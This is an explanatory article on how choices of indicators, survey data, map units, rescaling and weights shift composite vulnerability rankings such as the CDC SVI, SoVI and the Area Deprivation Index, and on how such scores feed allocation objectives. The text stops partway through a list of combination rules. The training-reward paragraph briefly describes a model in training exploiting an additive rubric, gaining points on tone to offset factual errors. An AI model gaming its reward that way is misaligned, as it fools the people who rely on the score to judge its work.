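# How Construction Choices Change Composite Equity Scores and the AI Objectives That Use Them

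## Composite scores, equity weights and objective functions

Savelberg, Casali and colleagues (2025) found that switching from one standard method to another on the same data moves three-quarters of Burkina Faso's 351 communes by more than 100 places in a ranking of social vulnerability (*Comparing hierarchical and inductive methods reveals fundamental differences in social vulnerability rankings*).

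Social vulnerability is the set of social and economic conditions that leave some people less able to prepare for, cope with and recover from a disaster such as a flood or an epidemic. Researchers and agencies cannot observe it directly, so they estimate it with a composite score (or index), which is one number made by rescaling, weighting and combining several indicators. Each indicator is a measured input, such as the poverty rate.

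Economists and statisticians had long used composite scores to compare countries. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites a review that counted more than 160. Disaster researchers adopted them later, with an index of the economic vulnerability of small island states in 1995 and Susan Cutter's Social Vulnerability Index in 2003. *A Comparative Analysis of Disaster Risk, Vulnerability and Resilience Composite Indicators* (Beccari, 2016) counted 106 methods in the field. Each used between 2 and 235 variables, and together they used 2,298 different ones. Typically, experts chose the variables from existing statistics and added them up with equal weights.

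Much of this matters beyond mapmaking because people act on the scores. When aid is short, agencies have to decide who gets help first. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on humanitarian allocation, describes how they increasingly make that decision using vulnerability scores and machine-learning models that rank households. It argues that, with reduced budgets, there is no manual way to prioritise at this scale.

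### From indicators to a ranking

A specification is one complete set of construction choices: the indicators, the data, the map unit, the rescaling, the weights and the rule for combining the indicators. The example here applies one specification to four invented districts. The left half of the table gives three indicators in per cent, and the right half gives them after rescaling.

| District | Poverty | Over 65 | No car | Poverty, rescaled | Over 65, rescaled | No car, rescaled |
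|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 10 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| B | 25 | 22 | 12 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.100 |
| C | 20 | 15 | 30 | 0.333 | 0.417 | 1.000 |
| D | 10 | 20 | 15 | 0.000 | 0.833 | 0.250 |

Normalisation rescales indicators so that they can be combined. The table uses the min-max method, which subtracts the lowest value and divides by the difference between the highest and the lowest. Poverty runs from 10 to 40, so district B gets (25 − 10) / 30 = 0.5. Two other methods are common. A z-score subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. A percentile rank is the share of places that a given place equals or exceeds, so it doesn't reflect the distances between values.

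Next come the weights. The stated weight of an indicator is the number by which the formula multiplies it, here one third for each. Adding the weighted values gives the scores:

- C: (0.333 + 0.417 + 1.000) / 3 = 0.583
- B: (0.500 + 1.000 + 0.100) / 3 = 0.533
- D: (0.000 + 0.833 + 0.250) / 3 = 0.361
- A: (1.000 + 0.000 + 0.000) / 3 = 0.333

An agency with money for two districts would fund C and B. District A ranks last, although its poverty rate is twice that of C and four times that of D. This can happen because adding indicators permits compensation, meaning that a good value on one can offset a bad value on another. A has few pensioners and few households without a car, so it scores zero on both indicators, which offsets most of its poverty score. A geometric mean, which multiplies the values instead of adding them, would allow less compensation.

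An indicator's actual influence is how much of the variation in the final score it accounts for. This also depends on how widely the indicator varies and whether it is correlated with the others, so poverty with a stated weight of one third may account for more or less than a third of the variation.

### Two American indices

The two best-known indices in the United States follow this same chain and make different choices at nearly every link.

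The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR) publish the Social Vulnerability Index (SVI). It is a hierarchical index, which means that the agencies group the indicators into themes and then combine the themes. The 2022 version has 16 indicators, computed for every census tract, a subdivision of a county.

- Socioeconomic status (five indicators): income below 150 per cent of the poverty line, unemployment, housing costs, no high school diploma, no health insurance.
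- Household characteristics (five): people aged 65 and over, people aged 17 and under, disability, single-parent households, limited English.
- Racial and ethnic minority status (one).
- Housing type and transportation (five): buildings with ten or more units, mobile homes, crowding, no vehicle, group quarters such as dormitories and nursing homes.

CDC/ATSDR turn each indicator into a percentile rank, add up the ranks within each theme, add the four theme sums and rank the total. A tract with a final score of 0.85 is more vulnerable than about 85 per cent of tracts.

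In CDC/ATSDR's documentation, the overall SVI score ranks the sum of the four theme sums, so each of the 16 indicators has a stated weight of one sixteenth. Minority status is the only indicator in its theme, so that theme counts for one sixteenth, while each of the other three counts for five sixteenths. Yet the agencies' *SVI Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* describe the variables as equally weighted "as are the four theme rankings", and both cannot hold when the themes differ in size. *Quantifying uncertainty due to sampling error in a social vulnerability index* (Saba and Ash, 2026) instead sums the four theme ranks in its replication, which gives minority status a quarter of the stated weight and every other indicator roughly a twentieth. Both methods are defensible, but they weight the indicators differently under the same index name.

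Percentile ranks also make a place's score depend on which other places it is ranked against. Ranked with data for Georgia alone, Fulton County was the 117th most vulnerable of the state's 159 counties in 2018. When CDC/ATSDR computed the ranks against the whole country, it came 125th of the same 159. The county itself had not changed, but its percentile on each indicator had shifted by a different amount from those of other Georgia counties, which changed the order of the summed scores.

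Cutter's index, SoVI, is inductive, meaning that it is built from statistical components of many indicators. The University of South Carolina's *Social Vulnerability Index for the United States* starts from 29 variables per county, puts them on a common scale and runs a principal components analysis. This technique uses the correlations among social statistics. Counties with high incomes, for example, tend to have expensive houses and few poor residents. The analysis finds the weighted mixture of variables that captures as much of the difference between counties as possible, then another mixture, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on. In the 2019 version, seven components account for 73 per cent of the variance. The researchers label each component by what it seems to contain (wealth, age dependency or service-sector employment, for example),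 set its sign so that higher means more vulnerable, and add the components up.

Hierarchical designs are more common than those based on principal components. Beccari classified 70 of the 106 methods as hierarchical or nearly so, and 17 as based on principal components. The Burkina Faso comparison was between INFORM, a hierarchical index from the European Commission, and a SoVI-style principal components analysis. Agencies also switch between indices. In a 2023 update, FEMA, the American disaster agency, moved the social vulnerability part of its National Risk Index to the CDC's SVI. The metadata for FEMA's *Tornado Risk Index Rating, County, National Risk Index* list another source, the Census Bureau's Community Resilience Estimates.

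### Who counts as worse off

A composite score used to set priorities depends partly on facts that data can help establish, such as whether households without a car fare worse in an evacuation. Its designers also have to decide how much one kind of disadvantage should matter relative to another, because data alone can't determine this.

The choice of indicators determines which disadvantages a composite score counts. The original SoVI included the share of foreign-born residents who were recent migrants, but the researchers later replaced this with limited English proficiency, according to the University of South Carolina's *Changes in SoVI®*. Savelberg and colleagues criticise the inductive method for placing such judgements inside a statistical procedure, where users with little training in models will struggle to find or challenge them. They give the example of migrants, whom Cutter's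 early work treated as reducing resilience, although newer evidence suggests that people who have come through a hard journey may be unusually resilient.

Normalisation affects how much a one-point change in each indicator counts. Across the four districts, poverty rates span 30 percentage points and the share of residents over 65 spans 12, but both are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With equal weights, one extra percentage point of residents over 65 therefore raises a district's score as much as two and a half extra points of poverty. This ratio results from which four districts are in the table, and I doubt that anyone would defend it on its merits.

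The next step is weighting, and the OECD handbook states that "weights are essentially value judgements". This applies to equal weights too, which the handbook warns can disguise the lack of any statistical or empirical basis for choosing others. Deriving the weights from a principal components analysis does not remove the value judgement. The method gives more weight to indicators that vary a lot and move together, and such indicators can have little effect on anyone's chances in a flood.

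The rule for combining the indicators then determines which indicators can compensate for others. INFORM and SoVI both permit compensation. Savelberg and colleagues ask whether access to television really helps a commune cope with an influx of displaced people, though an additive score counts it as helping by construction.

Some statisticians conclude that one should stop at a good set of separate indicators and never merge them. One argument for merging is that a single figure gets the attention of the press and policymakers. Another is that an official with one budget and a page of separate indicators still has to rank the districts, and will do so using unstated weights that nobody can inspect. The OECD holds that a composite can be valid without objectively correct weights, provided that the whole process is transparent and the makers test it.

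Uncertainty analysis recomputes a score under many specifications or data draws to see how much the results vary. Sensitivity analysis attributes that variation to individual choices. Beccari found that only 19 per cent of the 106 methods included either analysis, and just one had a comprehensive one.

### Four routes into an objective function

An objective function is the quantity that designers build or train an algorithm to maximise or minimise. For a utility company after a storm, it might be the total cost of the outage. *Restoring Power Fairly* (Mao, Mehrani and colleagues, 2026) starts from an objective of this kind, which adds the cost of supplying electricity to the economic cost of unmet demand. Grid planners know that under such an objective crews go where the big loads are, and small or isolated communities can wait much longer. A composite score can enter such a problem in four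 ways.

An equity weight is a multiplier that makes a benefit or loss count for more when it falls on a worse-off group. Mao and colleagues multiply each location's unmet demand, expressed as a fraction accumulated over the restoration period, by a vulnerability score. Their algorithm then minimizes the largest of these products. In a toy case from the paper, two places have equal demand and there is enough energy for half of the total. Treating them alike gives each half of what it needs. If their vulnerability scores are 2 and 1, the best split gives the more vulnerable place two thirds of what it needs and the other one third. The weighted unmet demand is then equal, because 2 × 1/3 = 1 × 2/3.

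When an objective multiplies by the score, the score's size matters as well as the ranking. Suppose a crew can reconnect either 100 households in district A or 60 in district C, and the objective is households multiplied by score. A's project has an objective value of 33.3 and C's has 35.0, so the crew goes to C. A household in C counts as much as 1.75 households in A. Nobody chose that figure, which is 0.583 divided by 0.333 and results from min-max rescaling. A worse problem is that a district with the lowest value on all three indicators would score 0, so its outages would not count in the objective. Mao and colleagues also require that every location keep at least a set fraction of the service it would get from a plan that ignores vulnerability, which protects such a district if the fraction is above zero.

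Regret is the value lost by acting on one specification when another is the right one. In the same example, if poverty alone were the right indicator, A's multiplier would be 1 and C's would be 0.333. The project in A would then be worth 100 and the one in C 20, so the regret from sending the crew to C would be 80.

When the score is used as a **quota or constraint**, it limits the plans the algorithm may choose from but isn't part of the quantity the algorithm maximises. The utility could maximise the number of households reconnected, subject to at least half of all crew hours going to the two highest-scoring districts, B and C. This rule changes nothing if the most efficient plan already sends 60 per cent of the hours there, but it may greatly reduce the number of households reconnected if that plan sends only 20 per cent. The scores affect the result only by determining which two districts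 are protected.

**As an eligibility cut-off.** A cut-off is the score or rank above which a place qualifies for something. California applies one to CalEnviroScreen, its pollution and vulnerability score. With a cut-off of 0.5, districts C and B can apply for a grant, and D and A cannot. B qualifies by a margin of 0.033, and the gap between C and B has no effect on eligibility. Cut-offs can also apply to households. Togo's Novissi programme, which *AllotNet* discusses, used mobile-phone data to rank households and reach the poorest 29 per cent. CDC/ATSDR flag tracts in the top tenth in their SVI database but set no required cut-offs, so an agency that needs one usually has to choose its own.

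**As a training reward.** In reinforcement learning, a training program generates attempts from a model, gives each a number called the reward, and adjusts the model so that high-reward behaviour becomes more likely. Developers can train an allocation system on benefits multiplied by a vulnerability score, which makes the score a multiplier in the reward. For language models, the reward may itself be a composite. A rubric reward combines judged criteria, such as accuracy and tone, using weights and a combination rule, as any index does. Unlike District B, which cannot add pensioners to stay above a cut-off, a model in training changes in whatever way raises its score. If the criteria are simply added up, easy points on tone can offset factual errors.

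## Choosing indicators, data and map units

The four-district example began with finished percentages. To produce them, a designer must choose which indicators represent vulnerability, which data measure them and which areas to rank. The designer makes these choices before setting any weights, and any of them can change the ranking.

### What the indicators stand for

Most indicators stand in for something that nobody has measured. The share of households without a vehicle, for instance, stands in for the share of people who would struggle to evacuate. That is reasonable in a small town with no buses, but many comfortable households in the centre of a big city own no car, so the same percentage is a less reliable sign of difficulty evacuating there.

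The CDC index and SoVI use quite different indicators. *Social and environmental vulnerability to flooding* (Hinojos, McPhillips and colleagues, 2023) lists the 29 indicators it took from SoVI. They don't include disability, which is one of the CDC index's 16 indicators. They do include the shares of residents who are women, who rent and who work in service industries, none of which are in the CDC index. The two also measure shared topics differently. The CDC index counts everyone aged 17 and under, whereas the SoVI list combines children under five with people over 65. The CDC index puts all minority residents into one indicator, while SoVI has separate ones for Black, Asian, Native American and Hispanic residents.

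*An Internal Validation Assessment of Scale Across Social Vulnerability Index Model Structures* (2025) reports an experiment that swapped these two indicator sets while also varying the map units and the study boundary. The choice of indicators caused more of the variation in ranks than any other factor, whichever way the researchers built the index. This may be partly because replacing a whole set of indicators is a drastic change. Replacing a single indicator would presumably move the ranks less, though it can still matter greatly for places near a cut-off, as California's choice of health indicators does.

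*A systematic scoping review of the social vulnerability index*, which covers 246 articles on 20 kinds of hazard and disaster in 91 countries, found that indicators were relatively similar across hazards, scales and places, even though a heatwave and a flood endanger different people. Beccari's count of 2,298 different variables is consistent with this finding if designers keep measuring the same few topics in slightly different ways. They probably choose similar indicators partly for convenience, because census offices publish the same kinds of statistics everywhere.

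In *Validating Social Vulnerability Index Models*, a 2025 dissertation by Hinojos, experts marked on a map the areas they considered vulnerable or subject to environmental injustice. They disagreed with one another and with the indices, but they marked some areas of concern that the indices had missed. Local knowledge is therefore useful for finding gaps, even if it can't produce one agreed list.

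### What a survey can measure

Nearly all the figures in both American indices come from the American Community Survey. The Census Bureau introduced it in 2005 as a rolling monthly survey of about 250,000 households, according to *Advances in mapping population and demographic characteristics at small-area levels*. It replaced the census "long form", which had gone to one household in six. For areas as small as a tract, the Bureau pools five years of answers, so the CDC's 2022 index describes average conditions from 2018 to 2022.

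Even five years of answers may come from few households in a given tract. Sampling error is the difference between the survey's estimate and the figure that the same questions would yield if every household answered. The Bureau estimates its likely size by recalculating each figure 80 times from reweighted versions of the sample. It then computes:

standard error = √[(4/80) × sum of (recalculated figure − published figure)²]

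margin of error = 1.645 × standard error

The margin gives a 90 per cent confidence interval. The CDC publishes these margins alongside its index but does not carry them into the scores. Saba and Ash did so for eight southeastern states. They left out 95 tracts with no residents, which left 17,113, and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs:

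1. For each indicator in each tract, they took the published estimate as the centre of a bell curve and worked out its width from the margin of error. For a poverty rate of 20 per cent with a margin of 6 points, the standard error is about 3.6 points.
2. They drew a random value from each curve, forcing impossible percentages back into the range from 0 to 100. In the poverty example, about two thirds of the draws would fall between 16 and 24 per cent.
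3. They recalculated the whole index from the drawn values, ranking all the tracts afresh on every indicator and theme.
4. They repeated this 10,000 times and recorded how each tract's score and category varied.

Saba and Ash's simulation draws each indicator separately, so it leaves out errors that are linked across indicators. Because the same households answer all the questions, a sample that happens to include too many poor families will probably also overstate the number without insurance or a car.

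### How ranks spread an error

With percentile ranking, sampling error in one tract's estimate can change other tracts' ranks. Suppose five tracts have estimated poverty rates of 18, 19, 20, 21 and 30 per cent. Their percentile ranks are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. If the first tract's estimate is 20.5 instead of 18, its rank rises to 0.6. The tracts at 19 and 20 per cent drop to 0.2 and 0.4, although their own estimates have not changed. The estimate for the tract at 30 per cent could be off by eight points in either direction without changing any tract's rank.

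An error's effect on the ranking therefore depends on both its size and how many tracts have similar values. Where thousands of tracts have similar values, a small error moves a tract past many of them, and each one it passes shifts one place in the other direction. Errors can also change other tracts' categories. The top fifth always holds a fifth of the tracts, so when an error lifts one tract into it, another drops out.

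Saba and Ash measured the resulting instability in two ways. The first is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a tract's simulated scores divided by their mean, times 100. They treated values of 40 or more as low reliability. The second is entropy, which captures how often a tract changes category. If p is the share of simulations in which a tract lands in a given fifth of the ranking, its entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the five fifths and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A tract that always lands in the same fifth scores 0, one that lands in two fifths equally often scores 0.43, and one that lands in all five equally often scores 1.

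| Part of the CDC index | Mean coefficient of variation | Tracts with low reliability | Mean entropy, rural | Mean entropy, urban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | 22.6 | 12% | 0.439 | 0.349 |
| Household characteristics | 37.6 | 39% | 0.696 | 0.598 |
| Racial and ethnic minority status | 17.2 | 9% | 0.232 | 0.253 |
| Housing type and transportation | 34.5 | 32% | 0.608 | 0.517 |
| Whole index | not given | 14% | 0.423 | 0.331 |

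Household characteristics were the least stable theme and minority status the most stable. Saba and Ash had expected socioeconomic status to be the least stable, because people on low incomes are less likely to take part in the survey. One likely reason for the result is that places with many pensioners tend to have few children, so the ranks for the two age groups partly cancel out. The theme sums then bunch together, and small errors reorder them. Another likely reason is that the household characteristics and housing themes include traits that are rare in many tracts, such as limited English or large apartment buildings. If an estimated 1 per cent of residents have such a trait and the standard error is 2 points, raising the negative draws to zero lifts the average draw to 1.4 per cent. That is enough to move a tract a long way in the ranking, because thousands of tracts are near zero.

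For the whole index, the average rural tract has about as much entropy as a tract that is equally likely to fall into either of two categories. Unstable tracts cluster in the Appalachians, in eastern Kentucky and along parts of the coast, while tracts in the centres of large cities are more stable.

The two measures can disagree about the same place. In parts of eastern Kentucky and Tennessee, the minority theme has low reliability by the coefficient of variation but also low entropy. Most residents there are white, so the tracts have very low scores on this theme. Dividing by a tiny mean inflates the coefficient, but entropy stays low because the tracts rarely leave the bottom category. Entropy is more useful for an agency that acts on categories.

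### How many tracts change category

Saba and Ash then assigned each tract to the fifth in which it landed most often and compared this with the CDC's own scores. Of the 3,418 tracts in the CDC's top fifth, 68 per cent stayed there, as did 68 per cent of those in the bottom fifth. The paper's headline figure, that about a third of tracts shift category, comes from these two groups. In the middle three fifths, only 38 to 43 per cent of tracts kept their category. Overall, 52 per cent of tracts (8,832 of 17,081) did. Of the tracts in the top tenth, which the CDC flags for special attention, 58 per cent stayed there.

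These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's correlation of 0.99 between the CDC scores and the average simulated scores. If the differences between the two follow a bell curve, a correlation that high would put only about one tract in eight into a different fifth, but the paper reports nearly half. Some tracts in the CDC's extreme categories almost never landed there in the simulations, which is odd when the draws centre on the CDC's own inputs. Saba and Ash's version also gives minority status more weight than the CDC's documentation does, so some of the movement may not come from sampling. The entropy results are more reliable because they come from the simulations alone.

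### Sampling error and disagreement over construction

If the Census Bureau could interview every household, the spread in these simulations would disappear, but the CDC index and SoVI would still rank places differently because their designers disagree about which indicators to include and how to combine them. Statisticians call the uncertainty from sampling aleatoric and the uncertainty from modelling choices epistemic.

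A percentage of survey draws means something different from a percentage of specifications. If a tract lands in the top fifth in 70 per cent of draws, that figure rests on margins of error that the Bureau has estimated. The percentage of specifications that put the tract there depends on which ones a researcher decided to try, so adding ten more versions of SoVI would change it without any new information about the tract.

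In *Quantifying the Impact of Sampling Error in Composite Index Construction*, Feldmeyer, Folch and Tate (2026) carried the survey's margins of error through indices with different normalisation, weights and combination rules, and used a sensitivity analysis to compare how much the margins and the design choices affected the scores. They conclude that methodological choices shape the scores as much as empirical realities do. An agency that reports only survey error therefore leaves out a large part of the uncertainty.

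Feldmeyer and colleagues also found that the communities most affected by social vulnerability often have the most uncertain data. Saba and Ash found that tracts with higher scores had much lower coefficients of variation (a correlation of −0.865), but this is poor evidence that surveys measure vulnerable places better. Much of the correlation arises because the coefficient divides a score's variation by the score itself. If two tracts have scores of 0.1 and 0.9 and both vary by 0.05, their coefficients are 50% and about 6%, although both scores were measured equally precisely.

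Saba and Ash suggest that designers might give less weight to indicators with unreliable data. This would make the scores steadier, but the noisiest theme is the one that contains disability, single parenthood and limited English, and a small sample is no reason to think disability matters less in a flood. Designers who follow the suggestion should state that they are trading relevance for stability.

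### The size and shape of the areas

The survey also publishes estimates for block groups, which are subdivisions of a tract. Suppose a county has one poor block group of 1,000 people with a poverty rate of 40 per cent, and 3,000 other residents with a rate of 10 per cent. The county's rate is 17.5 per cent. An agency that looks for areas with rates above 30 per cent will identify the block group and its 1,000 residents if it uses block groups, but will miss them if it uses counties.

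Moving the borders can have the same effect without changing the size of the areas. If new borders split the poor block group in half and join each half to 500 of its better-off neighbours, both new areas have 1,000 people and a poverty rate of 25 per cent, and the agency again finds nobody. Geographers call this dependence on the size and shape of areas the modifiable areal unit problem.

In coastal Virginia, Hinojos and colleagues built SoVI for block groups, tracts and counties from the same survey. The index undercounted highly vulnerable people more as the units got larger. The principal components explained about 66 per cent of the variance among block groups and among tracts, and 84 per cent among counties. Averaging over many neighbourhoods removes much of the variation the components would need to explain, so the higher figure does not make counties the better unit. No indicator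 contributed consistently to the main component at all three scales.

Schmidtlein, Deutsch and colleagues (2008) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *A sensitivity analysis of the social vulnerability index*. They calculated SoVI at several scales in South Carolina and built 54 variants of it for each of three cities (Charleston, Los Angeles and New Orleans). As in Virginia, when the units were smaller, the components explained less of the variance and the scores spread out more. Yet the researchers' broad interpretation of the index remained fairly stable.

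The two studies are compatible, because the interpretation can stay stable even when the ranks change. In Virginia too, poverty, renting, lack of a car and households headed by women appeared among the top three components at every scale. Tracts and block groups will probably give a similar picture of which kinds of disadvantage matter in a region, but they may produce different lists of the 50 worst-off areas.

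### Where the study area ends

Changing the study boundary changes percentile ranks, as it did for Fulton County. In an inductive index, it also changes how the indicators are combined, because principal components analysis derives those combinations from the places inside the boundary. *Reproduction of Spielman et al.’s 2020 Evaluation of the Social Vulnerability Index* describes how Spielman and colleagues tested this by computing SoVI from national, regional and state data and comparing how each version ranked the same counties. They did this for ten states or groups of states and concluded that SoVI was not robust to the change in boundary.

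Hinojos, Roscoe and Grady (2026) combined these choices in *Examining the role of indicators and scale in social vulnerability index construction*. They compared block groups with tracts, used state, coastal and city boundaries, and applied the CDC and SoVI indicator sets. They built three kinds of index: inductive with z-scores, hierarchical with percentile ranks, and hierarchical with z-scores. That makes 36 possible combinations. Changing the scale or the indicators moved the clusters of high vulnerability on the map and changed the role of individual indicators in the index.

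The hierarchical index with z-scores gave the most consistent rankings and clusters, although neither the CDC's index nor SoVI uses that design. The design is plausibly more consistent because it does not recompute its components for every study area, and because z-scores, unlike percentile ranks, do not exaggerate small gaps between closely spaced values. However, consistency alone is a weak reason to choose an index, since an index can be consistent without measuring vulnerability.

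*Where scale matters for social vulnerability indices* (Nelson, 2025) compared 32 index variants that differed in map unit and geographic extent. A place's vulnerability designation switched in nearly 22 per cent of comparisons between 2019 and 2021. Across all variants, at least half of block groups switched at least once, and only 13,872 of more than 200,000 nationwide had relatively consistent scores. Nelson attributes part of this to real regional differences in the processes behind vulnerability, as with households without a car.

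Rural and tribal areas varied most in Nelson's comparisons, and rural tracts were also less stable in Saba and Ash's simulations. Changing the map unit cannot both show smaller pockets of poverty and give steadier estimates. Block groups would show the pockets, but each estimate would come from fewer interviews. Counties would give steadier estimates but hide the pockets.

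## Rescaling and combining indicators

After choosing the indicators, data and map units, a designer rescales the indicators and chooses a rule for combining them. In the four-district example, changing only the rescaling can put a different district first.

### Three ways to rescale

For a place with value x on an indicator, the usual formulas are:

- Min-max: (x − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)
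- Z-score: (x − mean) / standard deviation
- Percentile rank: (rank − 1) / (number of places − 1), where the lowest value has rank 1

This version of the percentile rank runs from 0 to 1. Another version, the share of places that a place equals or exceeds, gives slightly different numbers but the same order if there are no ties. The table shows the average of the three indicators for each district, with equal weights throughout.

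| Rescaling | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 0.333 | 0.533 | 0.583 | 0.361 | C, B, D, A |
| Z-score | −0.269 | 0.213 | 0.322 | −0.265 | C, B, D, A |
| Percentile rank | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.556 | 0.444 | B, C, D, A |

An agency with money for one district would fund C under the first two methods and B under the third. The difference comes mostly from car ownership. In C, 30 per cent of households have no car, twice the share in the district with the next-highest share. Min-max preserves that distance, so C leads B by 0.9 on this indicator. Percentile ranks record only that C ranks two places above B, so the lead shrinks to 0.667. B's lead over C on poverty (25 per cent against 20) doubles from 0.167 to 0.333, because neighbouring ranks are always the same distance apart.

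Whether an index should discard the distances between values depends on the indicator and the data. The index should keep those distances if twice as many households without a car means twice as many people to evacuate by bus. But if the 30 per cent figure might be a fluke of a small sample, percentile ranks limit its effect on the score.

Min-max has the opposite weakness, because the two most extreme places set the scale for all the others. Suppose a fifth district joins the table with 20 per cent poverty, 15 per cent of residents over 65 and 70 per cent of households without a car. The data for the original four districts have not changed, but C's rescaled value for cars drops from 1 to 0.333 and its overall score falls to 0.361, well below B's 0.511. A (0.333) also overtakes D (0.306). Designers often cap extreme values before rescaling to prevent this, but they then have to choose the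 cap.

Z-scores have no upper limit, so a skewed indicator can dominate a place's score. If only one of 100 places has mobile homes, its z-score is 9.95, whether they make up 1 per cent or 60 per cent of its homes. Most z-scores lie between −3 and 3, so this indicator alone could lift the place close to the top of an averaged index.

### An index that skipped the step

The Area Deprivation Index (ADI) ranks US census block groups on 17 measures of income, education, employment and housing. Singh published it in 2003, with weights from a principal components analysis of 1990 census data. A team at the University of Wisconsin later adapted it to block groups and publishes it on the Neighborhood Atlas website.

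The Area Deprivation Index (ADI) came to affect payments in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled Americans. Medicare pays some groups of doctors and hospitals, called accountable care organisations (ACOs), partly according to whether they keep spending below a benchmark. *Balanced Area Deprivation Index (bADI)* (Morid, Tillman and Halperin, 2025) describes how one Medicare programme, ACO REACH, raised the benchmark by $30 for patients in the most deprived tenth of areas and cut it by $6 for those in the least deprived half. In another, the Medicare Shared Savings Program, patients in areas at or above the 85th percentile of the ADI counted towards larger advance payments.

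Singh's weights were meant for z-scores, but the Wisconsin team multiplied them by raw values. Petterson (2023), in *Deciphering the Neighborhood Atlas Area Deprivation Index*, repeated the calculation for 236,136 block groups. The results matched the published percentiles exactly in 94.5 per cent of cases and were never more than one point off, which leaves little doubt that the team used raw values. The table shows four of the 17 measures, each at the value that marks the most deprived 15 per cent of block groups.

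| Measure | Weight | Raw value | Weight × raw value | Z-score | Weight × z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median home value | −0.0688 | $96,800 | −6,659.84 | −0.721 | 0.05 |
| Median income | −0.0977 | $36,854 | −3,600.64 | −0.884 | 0.09 |
| Share in poverty | 0.0977 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.800 | 0.08 |
| Share without a vehicle | 0.0694 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.562 | 0.04 |

With raw values, home value and income make up 98.8 per cent of the total score, and the 13 measures that aren't in dollars together make up less than 0.01 per cent. A rise in a block group's poverty rate from zero to 100 per cent would change its raw score by as much as a $1.42 drop in median home value.

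Adding the same constant to every score would change the shares of the total but not the ranking, so a large share doesn't by itself prove a large influence on the ranking. Petterson's more convincing test was to drop 15 of the 17 measures, leaving an index of only income and home value, which had a correlation of 0.999995 with the published percentiles. The published index had a correlation of −0.98 with home value alone, compared with −0.64 for a version Petterson built from z-scores.

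The correlation between the published and standardised versions was 0.72. Of the block groups at or above the 85th percentile in the standardised version, only 54.1 per cent also reached it in the published one. The differences follow house prices:

| Area | Block groups eligible, published ADI | Block groups eligible, standardised ADI |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, DC | none | 16% |
| California | 1.5% | 16.0% |
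| Kansas | 30% | 13.2% |
| Ohio | 28.7% | 18.3% |

Home value can also be misleading because the survey measures it only for owner-occupied homes, so a few expensive houses can make a neighbourhood of poor renters look well off. In the tenth of block groups with the lowest home ownership, the average poverty rate was 21 per cent, yet home values averaged about $350,000, compared with a national figure of about $291,000. The average margin of error for those home values was more than $105,000. Standardising keeps home value from determining most of the ranking, although it does not make the indicator more accurate.

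Petterson also recalculated the weights from 2020 data. Standardised scores using the new weights correlated at 0.988 with those using Singh's 1990 weights, so thirty years of change in the weights mattered far less than the decision not to rescale.

### The developers' reply and the index's replacement

Edward Hannan and colleagues noticed the problem before Petterson, tracing it to home values in New York State earlier in 2023. They found similar patterns in California and Vermont but described the problems as "not fatal flaws", according to the University at Albany's *Study Suggests Common Tool for Measuring Socioeconomic Disparities May be Flawed*.

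The index's developers, Powell, Sheehy and Kind (2023), dismissed the criticism in *The Area Deprivation Index Is The Most Scientifically Validated Social Exposome Tool* as "opinions without a well-validated and thoroughly evaluated alternative solution" and pointed to nearly 1,000 peer-reviewed papers that had used the ADI. Petterson answered that almost any decent measure of deprivation would correlate with health, because the indicators of deprivation correlate with one another. This seems right, since a link with health suggests that an index captures something relevant but can't show that it reflects all 17 of its indicators or that the right neighbourhoods are above the cut-off. The developers had a stronger point about alternatives, because a standardised version had not yet been through the same tests.

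In the same month, the Atlas released a fourth version that statistically adjusted for noisy survey estimates. Petterson found that 89.4 per cent of block groups changed percentile and about a fifth moved by ten points or more, although according to the change log the rankings would change very little. The adjustment addressed sampling error, which is a problem for block groups, but not the missing rescaling, and the new version still had a correlation of −0.94 with home values.

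In 2025, Morid and colleagues tested an alternative, a balanced index that uses the same 17 measures, converts them to z-scores and derives new weights. The median within-county correlation with home value was 0.90 for the ADI and 0.58 for the balanced index. The correlation fell from 0.63 to 0.27 in the New York metropolitan area but stayed at 0.62 in San Jose. A lower correlation is not necessarily better, since poor places often have cheap homes. The comparison with health is more informative. The balanced index correlated more strongly than the ADI with 33 of 36 clinical measures (the exceptions were heart disease, cancer and annual check-ups), and it also did better on life expectancy.

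Morid and colleagues also analysed medical claims from a million Medicare patients. Under the balanced index, patients in the most deprived areas cost less than those in the middle, and patients in the least deprived areas cost more. If the low spending reflects care that people needed but didn't get, a benchmark based on past spending would underpay the organisations that serve them. The three researchers work at Optum, part of UnitedHealth, which sells private Medicare plans and so has a financial interest in how Medicare adjusts its payments. Stanford researchers have also built a standardised version, the *Reproducible Area Deprivation Index (ReADI)*. It takes scores directly from the factor analysis, so nobody has to multiply weights by hand.

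Medicare has gradually moved away from the ADI. AJMC (2024) reported that ACO REACH replaced it with a new area measure for 2025. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, lists a Community Deprivation Index among the terms in its *PY2025 Financial Operating Guide*. CMS (2025) also removed a health equity adjustment from quality scores in the Shared Savings Program, starting in 2026. The adjustment had used the ADI, and CMS said other scoring rules had made it unnecessary.

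The following summer, CMS (2026) proposed to stop using the ADI for advance payments from 2028, citing "methodological issues". Under the proposal, an ACO would receive $45 a quarter for each patient who receives a low-income drug subsidy, qualifies for both Medicare and Medicaid, or lives in a rural county. It would receive $25 for each of its other patients, up to 10,000 patients. The proposed rule contains no composite score. It would still favour many places with cheap homes, because living in a rural county is enough to qualify a patient for the higher payment, but anyone who reads the rule can see that effect.

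The developers have not conceded the point. The Center for Health Disparities Research's *About the Neighborhood Atlas and Area Deprivation Index (ADI)* still describes the index as scientifically validated and reports that more than 2,500 papers have used it. Its list of limitations includes survey error and map units, but not standardisation.

### Rules for combining

Suppose x₁, x₂ and so on are a place's rescaled values, with higher meaning more vulnerable, and the weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1. Four simple rules are:

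- Arithmetic mean: w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …
- Geometric mean: x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × …
- Product: x₁ × x₂ × …
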